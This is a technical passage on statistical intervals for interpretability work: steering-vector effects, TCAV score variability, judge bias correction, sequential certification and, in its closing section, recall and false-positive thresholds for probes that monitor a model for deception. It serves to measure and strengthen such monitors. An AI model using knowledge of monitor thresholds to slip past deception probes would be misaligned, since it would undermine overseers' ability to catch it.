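With 400 test requests, a nominal 95% interval for θ(u*) contains the true value about 89% of the time, even with the added variance. With 4,000 requests, coverage falls to about half, because the interval narrows around 10.1 while θ(u*) is 12. Without the added variance, the same interval would still be valid for θ(û).

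A researcher can estimate the shrinkage by splitting the pairs into two halves and computing a direction from each. If the cosine between the two directions is c, the cosine between the full direction and u* is approximately √(2c/(1 + c)). In the example, c is 0.55, which gives 0.84, and dividing 10.1 by 0.84 recovers the 12 points. This correction works only if the effect is roughly proportional to the step. The researcher can instead leave the vector at its original length. The average effect is then 12 with a standard deviation of 0.6, but the vector is 19% longer than the signal it contains, and the extra noise may disrupt the model at high strengths.

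A more stable direction doesn't necessarily steer better. When Braun added instructions to the training prompts and left out the answer token, vectors from only 10 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the reference for most behaviours, but they steered no better than vectors from noisier prompts.

### Three ways to get the interval

The researcher can use held-out prompts alone, relearn the direction in a bootstrap, or add the variance analytically. The costs below are for 400 test requests.

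| Method | Target | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts | θ(û) | 400 steered and 400 unsteered answers |
| Bootstrap with 200 repetitions | θ(u*) | 80,000 steered answers, plus the unsteered ones |
| Analytic correction | θ(u*) | As for held-out prompts, plus a backward pass per request |

Held-out estimation goes wrong mainly when the two sets of prompts are not really separate, for example because they share templates or because the researcher used the test prompts to choose among layers or candidate directions. A researcher with few prompts may rotate folds and learn a new direction for each, but this estimates the average effect of several directions, none of which is the one they will publish.

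To bootstrap, the researcher resamples the original pairs with replacement, recomputes the direction and reruns the steering on a fresh resample of the test requests. The spread of the results across repetitions includes variation from both the pairs and the test requests. If pairs share a template, the researcher should resample whole templates.

The bootstrap also shrinks the effect a second time. Each resampled direction has the original noise plus about the same amount of new noise, so in the example with 100 pairs its cosine with u* is about 0.74 and its average effect is 8.9 points. The usual percentile interval, which takes the middle 95% of the bootstrap results, is therefore centred further from 12 than the original estimate of 10.1. The basic bootstrap interval reflects the results around that estimate, which moves the centre to 2 × 10.1 − 8.9 = 11.3.

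Some directions are difficult to relearn. A principal component can change sign between resamples, so the researcher has to align the signs before averaging. For an SAE feature, relearning the direction means training a new SAE on every resample and deciding which of its features matches the old one. The researcher will usually have to settle for θ(û).

The analytic correction takes little computation for a difference of means. Let g be the average gradient of the effect with respect to the unscaled vector v, and let Δᵢ be the activation difference for pair i. The added variance is the sample variance of the n numbers gᵀΔᵢ, divided by n, so the correction does not require a covariance matrix with 4,096 rows. If the researcher scales v to a vector û of length 1, they can compute g by taking the average gradient with respect to û, removing its component along v and dividing by the length of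 v.

The correction needs a smooth outcome such as a log-probability, so it doesn't work for answers scored by a judge. For a large step, the gradient should be evaluated at the steered activations. The formula still leaves out the shrinkage, so it should be used alongside the split-half check.

For most steering results, θ(û), estimated on held-out prompts, is the better target, provided the researcher publishes the vector and limits the claim to that vector. The second target is worth the extra work when other people will rely on the recipe.

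### TCAV and the variability of its scores

Researchers met this problem earlier with image classifiers. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which measures whether a concept such as stripes influences a class such as zebra. The researcher trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of striped images from those of random images. The concept activation vector (CAV) is at right angles to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side. For each zebra image x, the sensitivity is the rate at which the zebra output g rises as the activations h(x) move along the CAV:

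S(x) = ∇g(h(x))ᵀv

The TCAV score is the share of zebra images with a positive sensitivity. A score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent influence.

To guard against a meaningless CAV, researchers retrain it many times, typically 500, with new random images each time. They then use a t-test to compare the average score with 0.5. In practice, according to *Explaining Explainability* (2024), the striped images stay the same in every run, and researchers compare the scores with those from CAVs trained only on random images instead of with 0.5.

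The standard error in this test shrinks as the number of runs grows, and the researcher can add runs without collecting new striped images. Suppose a meaningless set of concept images gives an average score of 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs. After 500 runs the standard error is 0.0045, so 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) reports a false positive rate of 100% for the t-test. It proposes a permutation test that shuffles the labels of the examples, relearns the vector after each shuffle and compares the real result with the shuffled ones. Piratla and colleagues (2024) built the uncertainty into the explanation with a Bayesian estimate.

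Wenkmann and Garreau, in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out how the variation depends on the number N of random examples. For a CAV from logistic regression, they prove that the vector is approximately normal around its limit, with covariance Σ/N. The sensitivity for one image then has variance

∇gᵀ · Σ · ∇g / N

This is the added variance described earlier, for a single input. The experiments checking this result used images, tables, text and vision-language models, with 50 CAVs trained at each of several values of N from 10 to 300.

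Adding random examples reduces the variance of some quantities much less than others. In most settings, the variance of the TCAV score fell at first and then levelled off. If an image's true sensitivity is close to zero, a small error in the CAV can flip the sign of the estimated sensitivity, and even with a more precise CAV the sign is about equally likely to be positive or negative. Averaging the score over s independent runs reduces its variance in proportion to 1/s.

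The variance of the vector itself doesn't always follow the 1/N rule closely. For one layer of an image model, the curve fitted to the variance of CAVs from a support vector machine, the original TCAV default, was 3.01/N + 0.488, so going from 10 to 300 random examples lowers the variance by only 37%. For a difference of means, the curve was 7.24/N + 0.011, and the same increase lowers the variance by 95%. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means for steering, with as many random examples as is practical.

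Their theorem treats the concept examples as fixed, although these are usually the scarce ones. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, treat both sets as random. For a difference of means, with n₁ random examples and n₂ concept examples,

Cov(v) = Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariances of the activations in each group. With 300 random images, 50 striped ones and equal covariances, the striped images account for six-sevenths of the variance. Retraining on new random images would never reveal that part.

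### What α-TCAV repairs

Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no vote for each image with a graded one. They divide the sensitivity by its own standard error τ, which comes from projecting the covariance of the CAV onto that image's gradient. The new score averages

Φ(κ · S(x)/τ)

over the images, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and κ sets how sharp the vote is. An image with a sensitivity near zero now counts as about one half. With κ = 1, each vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the observed one and no prior information. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score has the same expected value as the average of s separate TCAV runs, but needs only one CAV and never has a larger variance.

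This makes the score less overconfident, but a neutral concept's score still doesn't converge as the sample grows. S(x) and τ shrink together, so for a truly neutral image their ratio remains a random draw from a standard normal. The vote's variance is 0.25 for the original score and 0.083 with κ = 1, whatever the sample size. It is 0.05 for an average of five runs and 0.032 for the α-TCAV version that matches them.

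A researcher who wants to report an effect with a confidence interval should therefore use the average sensitivity rather than the share of sensitivities that are positive, because the variance of the average does fall with more examples. For a fixed CAV, the average sensitivity is the intervention attribution for a unit step along that CAV.

Schnoor and colleagues tested the scores on bird photographs, using ten attributes, ten species and 250 redrawn CAVs per setting. The version that matches repeated TCAV had the lowest variance of the four methods, and smoothing hardly changed the ranking of concepts. They also compared two reference directions. One pooled all the photographs, so it partly reflected which species tend to have the attribute, and the other was balanced, giving each species equal weight. Against the balanced reference, the error of some smoothed scores rose slightly with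 more data, because the scores were converging on the pooled direction and less sampling noise made the difference between the two directions more visible. An interval for θ(u*) has the same weakness if the examples mix the concept with something else.

### When different directions steer alike

A precise estimate of u* doesn't show that u* is the model's own politeness direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour alone can't identify a unique direction. Let J be the matrix of slopes of the model's output scores (logits) with respect to the activations. If Jw = 0 for some nonzero vector w, then adding any multiple of w to a steering vector v doesn't change its first-order effect on the logits, so infinitely many vectors have the same first-order effect.

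They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at a middle layer. For each of five traits, including politeness and formality, they computed v from 50 contrasting pairs. They then steered 100 held-out prompts with v alone and with v plus a random unit vector perpendicular to v, and scored the outputs with pretrained classifiers. They compared the two sets of scores using Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. Over ten random vectors per trait, the average d was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

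They also compared v with the first principal component of the activations. The cosine between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but d was at most 0.25. For sentiment in Llama, where the cosine was −0.54, d was 0.19.

The trait scores are consistent with no difference. If scores in the two conditions were independent, chance would give an average d of about 0.11 with 100 prompts in each. But d compares the two steered conditions with each other, so it would also be small if neither vector had much effect. This plausibly explains the sentiment result, because opposite vectors should have opposite effects under the linear approximation in the proof. The random vectors also had length 1, while the formula for v doesn't scale it to a fixed length, so the change may have been small relative to v. In another test, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute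 this to noisier classifiers, but noise in the scores normally lowers d because it increases the standard deviation.

The outputs were not the same, because adding an orthogonal vector as long as v moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as steering with v had. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that this shift is only 0.47 to 0.73 of the distance between the logits under v and those under a random vector of the same length. But a random vector is nearly orthogonal to v, so the two are about √2 times their length apart, and a ratio of about 0.71 would arise even if every direction affected the logits equally. The ratios for Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73.

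Their estimate that 86% to 94% of the activation space is inert is also weak evidence. It comes from the variation in activations across 200 prompts, which can span at most 199 of the 2,048 or 4,096 dimensions. They acknowledge that they didn't verify that the directions in which activations don't vary are the ones that don't affect the output.

The experiments therefore support the narrower conclusion that adding a random vector to a steering vector changes a trait score very little. High-dimensional geometry predicts this. In the worked example, adding a random vector of length 1 would typically change the 12-point effect by about 0.9 points.

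None of this affects an interval for θ(û), which is the effect of one specific vector. An interval for θ(u*) also remains meaningful, because the recipe still has a single limit, and errors in directions that don't matter to the outcome add nothing to the variance. But the interval applies to the effect of that recipe's direction, and another recipe may have a different limit with a similar effect.

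Braun compared steering vectors trained on seven kinds of prompt. The vectors had similar average effects, although the cosines between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. If one kind of vector steered a behaviour well, the others usually did too, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs. For individual prompts the correlations were much more mixed, and some were negative. An average effect may therefore hold for a vector trained on a different kind of prompt even when the effects on particular prompts do not.

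## Putting intervals on steering results

Once a researcher has fixed a steering vector, its effect is much easier to estimate than the effect of politeness in chat logs, because the researcher can run every request with and without the vector. The request's topic, length and difficulty are the same in both runs, so they cannot explain a difference in compliance.

The estimand in this section is θ(û), the average effect of one vector at a stated layer and strength, so the intervals don't include uncertainty in the direction itself. Double machine learning is mostly unnecessary here, because the researcher has no treatment assignment to model and observes both outcomes for each request. It can still narrow the interval. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 requests but can steer the model on only 400, picked at random. A cross-fitted model that predicts the effect from the request can use the other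 9,600. As in other randomised designs, a poor predictive model would reduce precision but add no bias.

### When the edit changes more than the concept

Researchers need to adjust again when they make a claim about the concept but the vector also changes something else. Suppose users rate a model's answers out of 100, and steering the model towards politeness raises the average rating by 6 points. If steering also makes the answers 50 words longer, and 50 extra words alone would raise ratings by 4 points, politeness accounts for only 2. Running more prompts narrows the interval around 6. To estimate the 2-point effect of politeness, the researcher needs answers in which length and politeness vary separately, and has to adjust for length, as Feldman and colleagues adjusted for other features of their steered texts. This adjustment again uses the doubly robust score, which requires overlap.

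*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and Lynch, 2024) found that for some concepts, spurious biases substantially affect how well steering works on each input. For example, if the polite answer was option A in most training questions, the vector may partly push the model towards A. Randomising the order of the options would remove this problem.

Steering can also damage text. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, made vectors for 36 writing styles and tested them on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. They found that the vectors could not reliably produce many of the styles without making the output incoherent.

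Dropping incoherent answers can create an apparent effect where there is none. Suppose a model complies with 90% of easy requests and 50% of risky ones, in equal numbers, for an average of 70%. Steering garbles 40% of the answers to risky requests and does nothing else. If the garbled answers are dropped, easy requests are overrepresented among the rest, and the compliance rate rises to 75%. It is safer to keep every answer, decide in advance how to score a garbled one, and report the effect on coherence with its own interval. Steering with random vectors of the same length also helps, because it shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all.

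### Running every prompt both ways

The basic procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the vector, layer, strength and scoring rule using one set of prompts, and do not use those prompts again.
2. Draw n new prompts from the population that the claim is about.
3. For each prompt, generate k outputs with steering and k without, and score them all in the same way.
4. Subtract the average score without steering from the average score with it. This gives one difference, dᵢ, per prompt.
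5. Average the differences to get the estimate, and divide their standard deviation by √n to get the standard error.
6. If the prompts come from templates, compute the standard error over templates instead.

The first step is easy to neglect. Subbiah and colleagues chose the layer and strength for each vector from its scores on five questions. They then used the same judge and the same kind of task to measure how well each style could be steered, and they describe this as the best case. With so few questions, a setting can score highest partly by luck.

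Averaging within each prompt matters because ten outputs for one prompt carry less information than ten outputs for different prompts. Let σ² be the variance of the score between repeated outputs for one prompt, and let τ be the standard deviation of the true effect across prompts. Then

SE = √[(τ² + 2σ²/k) / n]

Suppose an experiment has 200 prompts with 10 outputs per arm for each prompt, the output variance is 0.25, and effects vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3. The difference between the two arms' mean outputs on one prompt has a variance of 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.14, so the standard error of the average effect is √(0.14/200) = 0.026. A researcher who paired up the outputs and treated the 2,000 differences as independent would get a standard error of √(0.59/2,000) = 0.017. The nominal 95% interval would then cover the true average effect only about 80% of the time.

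The standard error in the example is 35% too small, and underestimates of this size seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

The formula also shows how to spend a fixed budget. Each of these designs uses 4,000 outputs:

| Prompts | Outputs per arm for each prompt | Standard error |
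|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.026 |
| 400 | 5 | 0.022 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.017 |

With 200 prompts, sampling more outputs per prompt cannot bring the standard error below 0.3/√200 = 0.021. Adding prompts is better if they are easy to obtain. Repeated outputs are useful when prompts are scarce, or when the researcher wants to know how the effect differs between prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which sets out paired and clustered standard errors for language-model evaluations, suggests analysing next-token probabilities. If the outcome is a single answer token, its probability contains no sampling noise, so one run per arm on each prompt gives a standard error of 0.021. The paper advises against changing the sampling temperature merely to reduce the variance. A different temperature would also change the estimand.

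Pairing, or running the same prompts with and without steering, greatly reduces the number of prompts needed. Suppose the compliance rate without steering varies across prompts with a variance of 0.12, unrelated to the size of the effect. If the researcher used a different set of 200 prompts for each arm, this variance would add to the variance of the estimated effect twice, once for each arm, and the standard error would be 0.044. Matching the paired design's standard error would take 2.7 times as many prompts in each arm.

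Templates work in the opposite direction. If the 200 prompts come from 20 templates, and half of the variance in the effect is between templates, the standard error is

√(0.045/20 + 0.095/200) = 0.052

This is twice the earlier figure. With only 20 templates, the interval should also extend 2.09 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96. For templates of unequal size, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) writes out the clustered formula, which for steering differences becomes

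SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (dᵢ − d̄)(dⱼ − d̄)

Here SE₀ is the ordinary standard error and the sum covers every ordered pair of different prompts from the same template. If prompts from one template tend to have similar effects, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. A bootstrap that resamples whole templates also accounts for this similarity, and the Python library *evalci* (2026) implements one for repeated outputs and other grouped data.

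### Correcting an automatic judge

If a language model scores the answers, its errors become part of the estimate. Let θ be the true compliance rate in one arm. Let q₁ be the share of compliant answers that the judge marks as compliant, and q₀ the share of refusals that it marks as refusals. The judge's compliance rate is then

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

If the judge's accuracy on each kind of answer, q₁ and q₀, is the same in both arms, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by J = q₁ + q₀ − 1. For example, a judge that is right 90% of the time about each kind of answer would measure a true effect of 12 points as 9.6 points.

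But the error rates may well differ between the arms, as with the earlier judge that mistakes polite refusals for compliance. Suppose the true compliance rate is 60% in both arms. Without steering, q₁ and q₀ are both 0.9, so the judge labels 58% of responses compliant. With steering, q₀ falls to 0.7 and the judge labels 66% compliant. The estimated effect is then 8 points, although the true effect is zero.

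One remedy is to measure q₁ and q₀ on human-labelled answers and solve the equation for θ:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from epidemiology. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives confidence intervals for the bias-corrected estimate and a way to divide the labels between types of response that makes the interval narrower. But the correction gives wrong results if the researcher measures error rates in one arm and applies them to both. In the example, using the unsteered arm's error rates for both would give estimates of 60% without steering and 70% with it, increasing the false effect from 8 points to 10.

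Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the same problem in comparisons between two models. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, J was 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. Applying the same correction to both models could produce a confidently negative estimate when the true difference was positive. The bias grows in proportion to 1/J, so it is worst for weak judges. Fiedler did not test steering, but the algebra is the same for two arms of a steering experiment, so the researcher needs human labels from both arms.

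Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses such labels without estimating q₁ or q₀. The researcher picks m requests at random and has people label the answers from both arms, ideally without telling them which answers came from the steered model. The judge scores these answers too, along with the answers to N other requests. Let d be a request's steering difference according to the human labels and d̂ its difference according to the judge. The estimate is

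θ̂ = (1/N) Σ d̂ᵢ + (1/m) Σ (dⱼ − d̂ⱼ)

where the first sum covers the N requests without human labels and the second covers the m requests with them. The first term is the judge's estimate of the effect, and the second corrects it by the judge's average error. Because the two sets of requests are separate, the variance is

Var(θ̂) = Var(d̂)/N + Var(d − d̂)/m

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that PPI is unbiased for a single rate at any sample size, and the same argument applies to a difference. They also prove that PPI has smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples.

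PPI has the same structure as the doubly robust score, with the judge in place of the outcome model and a known probability that each request gets a human label. A bad judge therefore widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate. Labeling only the answers that look interesting, however, can bias it.

A bad judge can even make PPI less precise than ignoring the judge. A refinement called PPI++ prevents this in large samples by giving the judge a weight λ:

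θ̂ = (1/m) Σ dⱼ + λ[(1/N) Σ d̂ᵢ − (1/m) Σ d̂ⱼ]

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The variance is smallest at

λ = Cov(d, d̂) / [Var(d̂)(1 + m/N)]

which the researcher estimates from the labelled requests.

Suppose the judge scores 2,000 requests and people label another 200. Let both d and d̂ have a variance of 0.27, as in the politeness study. The standard errors depend on how well the judge's differences correlate with the human ones:

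| Method | Correlation of 0.8 | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, with its bias uncorrected | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Human labels alone | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| PPI | 0.026 | 0.045 |
| PPI++ | 0.024 | 0.035 |

Using the judge's scores alone gives the narrowest interval, but it is centred on the wrong value. With the better judge, PPI is as precise as 400 human-labelled requests would be. The labelled requests contribute 80% of the PPI estimate's variance, so adding human labels would reduce the standard error more than having the judge score thousands more requests, which would lower it only from 0.026 to 0.023.

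The relevant correlation is between the judge's differences and the human differences, and it can be low even if the judge agrees with people on most individual answers. If steering changes few answers, most human differences are zero, and many of the judge's nonzero differences may come from its occasional errors.

If people label only some of the outputs for each prompt, the researcher should use those outputs to compute both d and d̂ for the correction, average each within the prompt, and then compute the variance over prompts. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) addresses a harder version of this problem in search evaluation, where people label single documents but the metric applies to a whole query.

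*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) provides some evidence on how PPI behaves in small studies. It simulated about 2,000 scenarios without a true effect for each of nine tests, combining different sizes of judge bias and noise. The PPI-corrected tests kept their false positive rates near the nominal level, whereas ordinary tests on raw judge scores gave false positives. Its software requires at least 15 labelled items, which is the minimum for the method to work at all, and an interval from 15 prompts will usually be very wide.

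A researcher can also show people the steered and unsteered answers side by side and ask which is more polite. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) developed a debiased machine learning method for such comparisons between models. It combines scarce human preferences with a judge's predictions and can choose which comparisons to send to people to get the shortest interval for a given budget. They point out that inserting the judge's predictions directly into the formula would carry the judge's bias into the estimate and make the interval invalid.

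### Checking the results as they come in

The intervals so far assume a fixed sample size, so they are invalid if the researcher stops when the results look clear. Suppose a vector has no effect, and the researcher checks an ordinary 95% interval after each of ten equal batches, stopping as soon as it excludes zero. They will report an effect about 19% of the time.

Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF), the framework in which Asiaee defines intervention effects as averages over stated distributions, gives intervals that allow for this. It requires a bounded score, usually between 0 and 1. For a sample size fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the estimate is within ε of the true average with probability 1 − δ if

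n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95% confidence and a margin of ±0.05, this takes 738 runs. The guarantee holds at any sample size and for any distribution of scores, but the runs must be independent, so repeated outputs for one prompt still have to be averaged.

A steering difference lies between −1 and 1, twice the range of a score between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality requires 2,952 prompts for the same margin. The usual formula based on the normal distribution would require about 415 in the politeness study. Hoeffding's inequality requires more because it allows for the largest variance that the range permits.

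To allow continual checking, Asiaee uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value at once with probability 1 − δ. A simple version divides the permitted error among the sample sizes, giving δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²) to size n, so that the shares add up to δ. The researcher can then stop at any point, for any reason, and the current interval is still valid. The interval is wider, however. After 738 runs the margin is ±0.11 instead of ±0.05, and reaching ±0.05 takes about 4,200 runs.

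A second version, based on betting, is much narrower when the scores vary little. For each candidate value of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the scores will differ from that value. If the candidate is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The 95% interval consists of all the candidates whose gambler has not yet reached 20 dollars.

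Asiaee tested both versions on a small network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The researcher keeps only some of the 512 units in a hidden layer and asks whether the smaller network still behaves like the original. To test this, CIF replaces some hidden values from one image with those from another, makes the corresponding change in both networks, and checks whether they predict the same digit. Fidelity is the share of these tests in which the two networks agree.

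With 256 units kept and each value swapped with probability 0.1, the best method had an estimated fidelity of 0.99. Certifying that this fidelity was at least 0.90 took 64 runs with the betting version and 1,141 with the Hoeffding version. When the swap probability was 0.5, the best fidelity was 0.69 and none of the smaller networks reached 0.90. The same network can therefore pass or fail depending on the distribution of interventions, so CIF requires the researcher to state that distribution.

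The GPT-2 Small experiment, which reuses the object-recipient task from the circuit studies, is closer to steering. Asiaee copied the activations of 3 to 13 attention heads from a clean prompt into an altered one and measured how much of the original behaviour came back. The average recovery was between 0.959 and 0.972. After 2,000 runs, the margin was about ±0.070 with the Hoeffding version and ±0.005 with the betting version. For the 13-head circuit, the betting version certified a recovery of at least 0.95 after 357 runs, which the Hoeffding version could not do with 2,000.

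The Hoeffding intervals contained the true value in all 500 repetitions of every setting, including settings with a check after every ten runs. Coverage for the betting intervals ranged from 93% to 100% across three confidence levels and was never below the nominal level.

CIF also lets the researcher concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. A share α of the sampling can follow any rule based on past results, while the rest follows the original distribution. Each score is weighted by its intervention's original probability divided by its actual probability, which keeps the estimand the same. No weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). This worked as intended but did not reduce the number of runs needed. A rule that learned from past failures took a median of 118 runs to show that a poor network's fidelity was below 0.70, compared with 88 for ordinary random sampling. Certifying a borderline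 network as good enough took a median of 3,800 runs with the rule and 1,217 with random sampling. Each median comes from only five repetitions.

In the GPT-2 experiment, Asiaee clips recovery to between 0 and 1, so a run where the intervention makes things worse counts as zero. If a steering study did the same with a vector that raises compliance by 0.42 on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.18 on the other half, it would report an average effect of 0.21 instead of the true 0.12. A steering study should use the full range from −1 to 1, even though this takes more runs.

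### What a narrow interval for the average can hide

The vector in that example has a negative effect on half the prompts, but its average effect is clearly positive. A researcher can make the interval around 0.12 as narrow as they like by using enough prompts.

Reversals are common in practice. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) used the same model and 36 behaviours as Braun. They learned each vector from 250 examples and ran 500 other prompts with and without it. For each prompt, they measured how far the vector shifted the model's preference towards an answer that matched the behaviour over one that did not. The average shift across behaviours was positive, but about a third of the individual shifts were in the wrong direction. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

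Braun and colleagues computed these shifts from the model's output scores rather than from sampled text, so the reversals are not sampling noise. However, a shift in the wrong direction may not change the model's answer if the model already scored one option much higher than the others.

The example with 200 prompts has a similar share of reversals if the average effect is 0.12, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.17, and the effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. In that case, 34% of prompts have a negative effect. With 20,000 prompts, the interval would shrink to between 0.115 and 0.125, but the share of reversals would still be 34%.

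The standard deviation alone doesn't determine this share. Effects of 0.42 on half the prompts and −0.18 on the other half also average 0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.3, but half of them are reversals. The researcher therefore needs to look at the distribution of effects across prompts.

When outputs are sampled, counting the prompts with a negative difference overstates the share of reversals, because noise turns some small positive effects into negative differences. In the normal example, the researcher would count about 37% as reversals with ten outputs per arm and 44% with one. In the politeness study, 32 compliant answers became refusals, but some would have changed anyway on a second run. The researcher can run the unsteered model twice to see how many answers change without steering.

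With repeated outputs, the researcher can also estimate how much the true effects vary. The variance of the per-prompt differences is 0.14, and output noise accounts for 2 × 0.25/10 = 0.05 of it. That leaves 0.09 for the true effects, or a standard deviation of 0.3. Under the normal assumption, 95% of prompts have effects between −0.47 and 0.71. This range describes variation across prompts and doesn't shrink with more data, so the researcher should report it separately from the confidence interval. If the outcome has no sampling noise, the researcher can also compute an interval for the share of prompts with reversed effects. If a third of 500 prompts show reversals, the 95% Wilson interval is about 29% to 38%.

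Some of the variation is predictable. Braun found that behaviours had larger effects and fewer reversals when the activation differences in the training pairs pointed in similar directions, and also when the activations for matching and non-matching answers were well separated along the vector. A researcher can check both before steering. In one model, these checks predict which behaviours will be unreliable, but not which prompts steering will push in the wrong direction. To look for those prompts, the researcher can define groups in advance, such as harmless and risky requests, and give each group its own interval.

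Effects also change with the kind of prompt. Subbiah and colleagues learned their vectors from short questions and applied them to writing emails and summaries. Many styles became much weaker, but the tweet style became stronger in both models. The comparison is imperfect because a different judge scored the emails and summaries on a different scale. The judge for the short questions had been validated against human judgments for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, which are not writing styles.

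*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found that the effect depended mainly on which dataset the vector was applied to, and much less on which dataset it was learned from. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors learned from any of the datasets worked on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but steering was not consistently effective on the other datasets. Those weaker results could not have been predicted from a confidence interval computed on GPQA prompts.

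Averaging over layers can hide reversals, just as averaging over prompts can. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) measures the effect on a trait as the change in a judge's score, averaged over several layers. If steering raised the score by 30 points at one layer and lowered it by 10 at another, the average would be a gain of 10 points and would not show the loss at the second layer.

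**Other models.** Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of models in *Steering off Course*, testing three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. One method, function vectors, condenses worked examples of a task into a vector and adds it to a prompt that has no examples. With the default settings, it reached 90% of the accuracy of a prompt with five worked examples in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. Searching over layers, strengths and numbers of attention heads raised this share to 52%. That figure is optimistic, because they reported the best setting for each combination and tested each task on only 50 word pairs.

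DoLa, a method that contrasts the predictions of late and early layers, raised accuracy on a test of truthfulness from 26% to 32% in the 7B version of the original Llama. But some models got worse, including Qwen 2 72B, where DoLa's best setting lowered accuracy from 44% to 39%.

For a claim about language models in general, the models are the sample. Suppose a vector learned by the same recipe raises compliance by an average of 12 points in five models, with a standard deviation of 10 points between them. The standard error is at least 10/√5 = 4.5 points, however many prompts the researcher runs. With five models, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the average, from about 0 to 24 points. It would be wider if several of the models came from the same family and responded similarly.

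## Putting intervals on probe-based safety claims

A developer who monitors a model with a probe might claim that it detects deception with 95% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Recall is the share of deceptive cases that the probe flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest cases that it flags. If the probe flags every transcript with a score s of at least t, then

recall = P(s ≥ t | deceptive)

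false-positive rate = P(s ≥ t | honest)

Both are proportions of the probe's decisions, and neither measures whether the model uses the information the probe detects. The standard confidence interval for a proportion accounts for only the first row of this table.

| Source of uncertainty | What could differ next time | How to allow for it |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | Which honest and deceptive transcripts are in the test | An exact or Wilson interval, or a bootstrap over templates |
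| Threshold | Which honest examples set it | Reset it in every resample, or measure its false-positive rate on new honest examples |
| Probe | Which examples trained it | Retrain it in every resample, unless the claim is about one published probe |
| Labels | Often nothing, because systematic errors recur | Estimate the error rates and adjust |
| Use | The mix of transcripts, and perhaps the kind of deception | Reweight for measured differences, and test in new settings for the rest |

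### Setting a threshold from honest examples

Suppose the researcher scores 1,000 honest transcripts and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. The probe flags exactly 1% of these transcripts by construction, so that figure is not evidence of its false-positive rate on new ones. If the transcripts are independent and no scores tie, the true false-positive rate of a threshold at the k-th highest of n scores follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. Here the distribution has a mean of 1.0%, and its middle 95% runs from about 0.5% to 1.7%.

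The threshold also affects recall. Suppose the probe's scores for honest and deceptive cases follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that a threshold with an actual false positive rate of 1% catches 95% of deceptive cases. A threshold with an actual rate of 0.5% then catches 92%, and one with an actual rate of 1.7% catches 97%.

A promise of "at most 1%" is riskier still, because the tenth-highest score gives a true rate above 1% in 46% of samples. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) demonstrates this failure and chooses the rank from exact probabilities instead. The chance that the k-th highest score breaks a limit α is

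P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k − 1)

As *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out, the chance of breaking the limit depends only on the threshold's rank, the limit and the sample size, so the method works for any kind of probe. With 1,000 honest transcripts, a threshold at the sixth-highest score breaks the 1% limit 7% of the time, and one at the fifth-highest breaks it 3% of the time. A researcher who wants 95% confidence should therefore use the fifth-highest, which lowers recall somewhat. With fewer than 299 honest transcripts, even a threshold at the highest score doesn't give 95% confidence.

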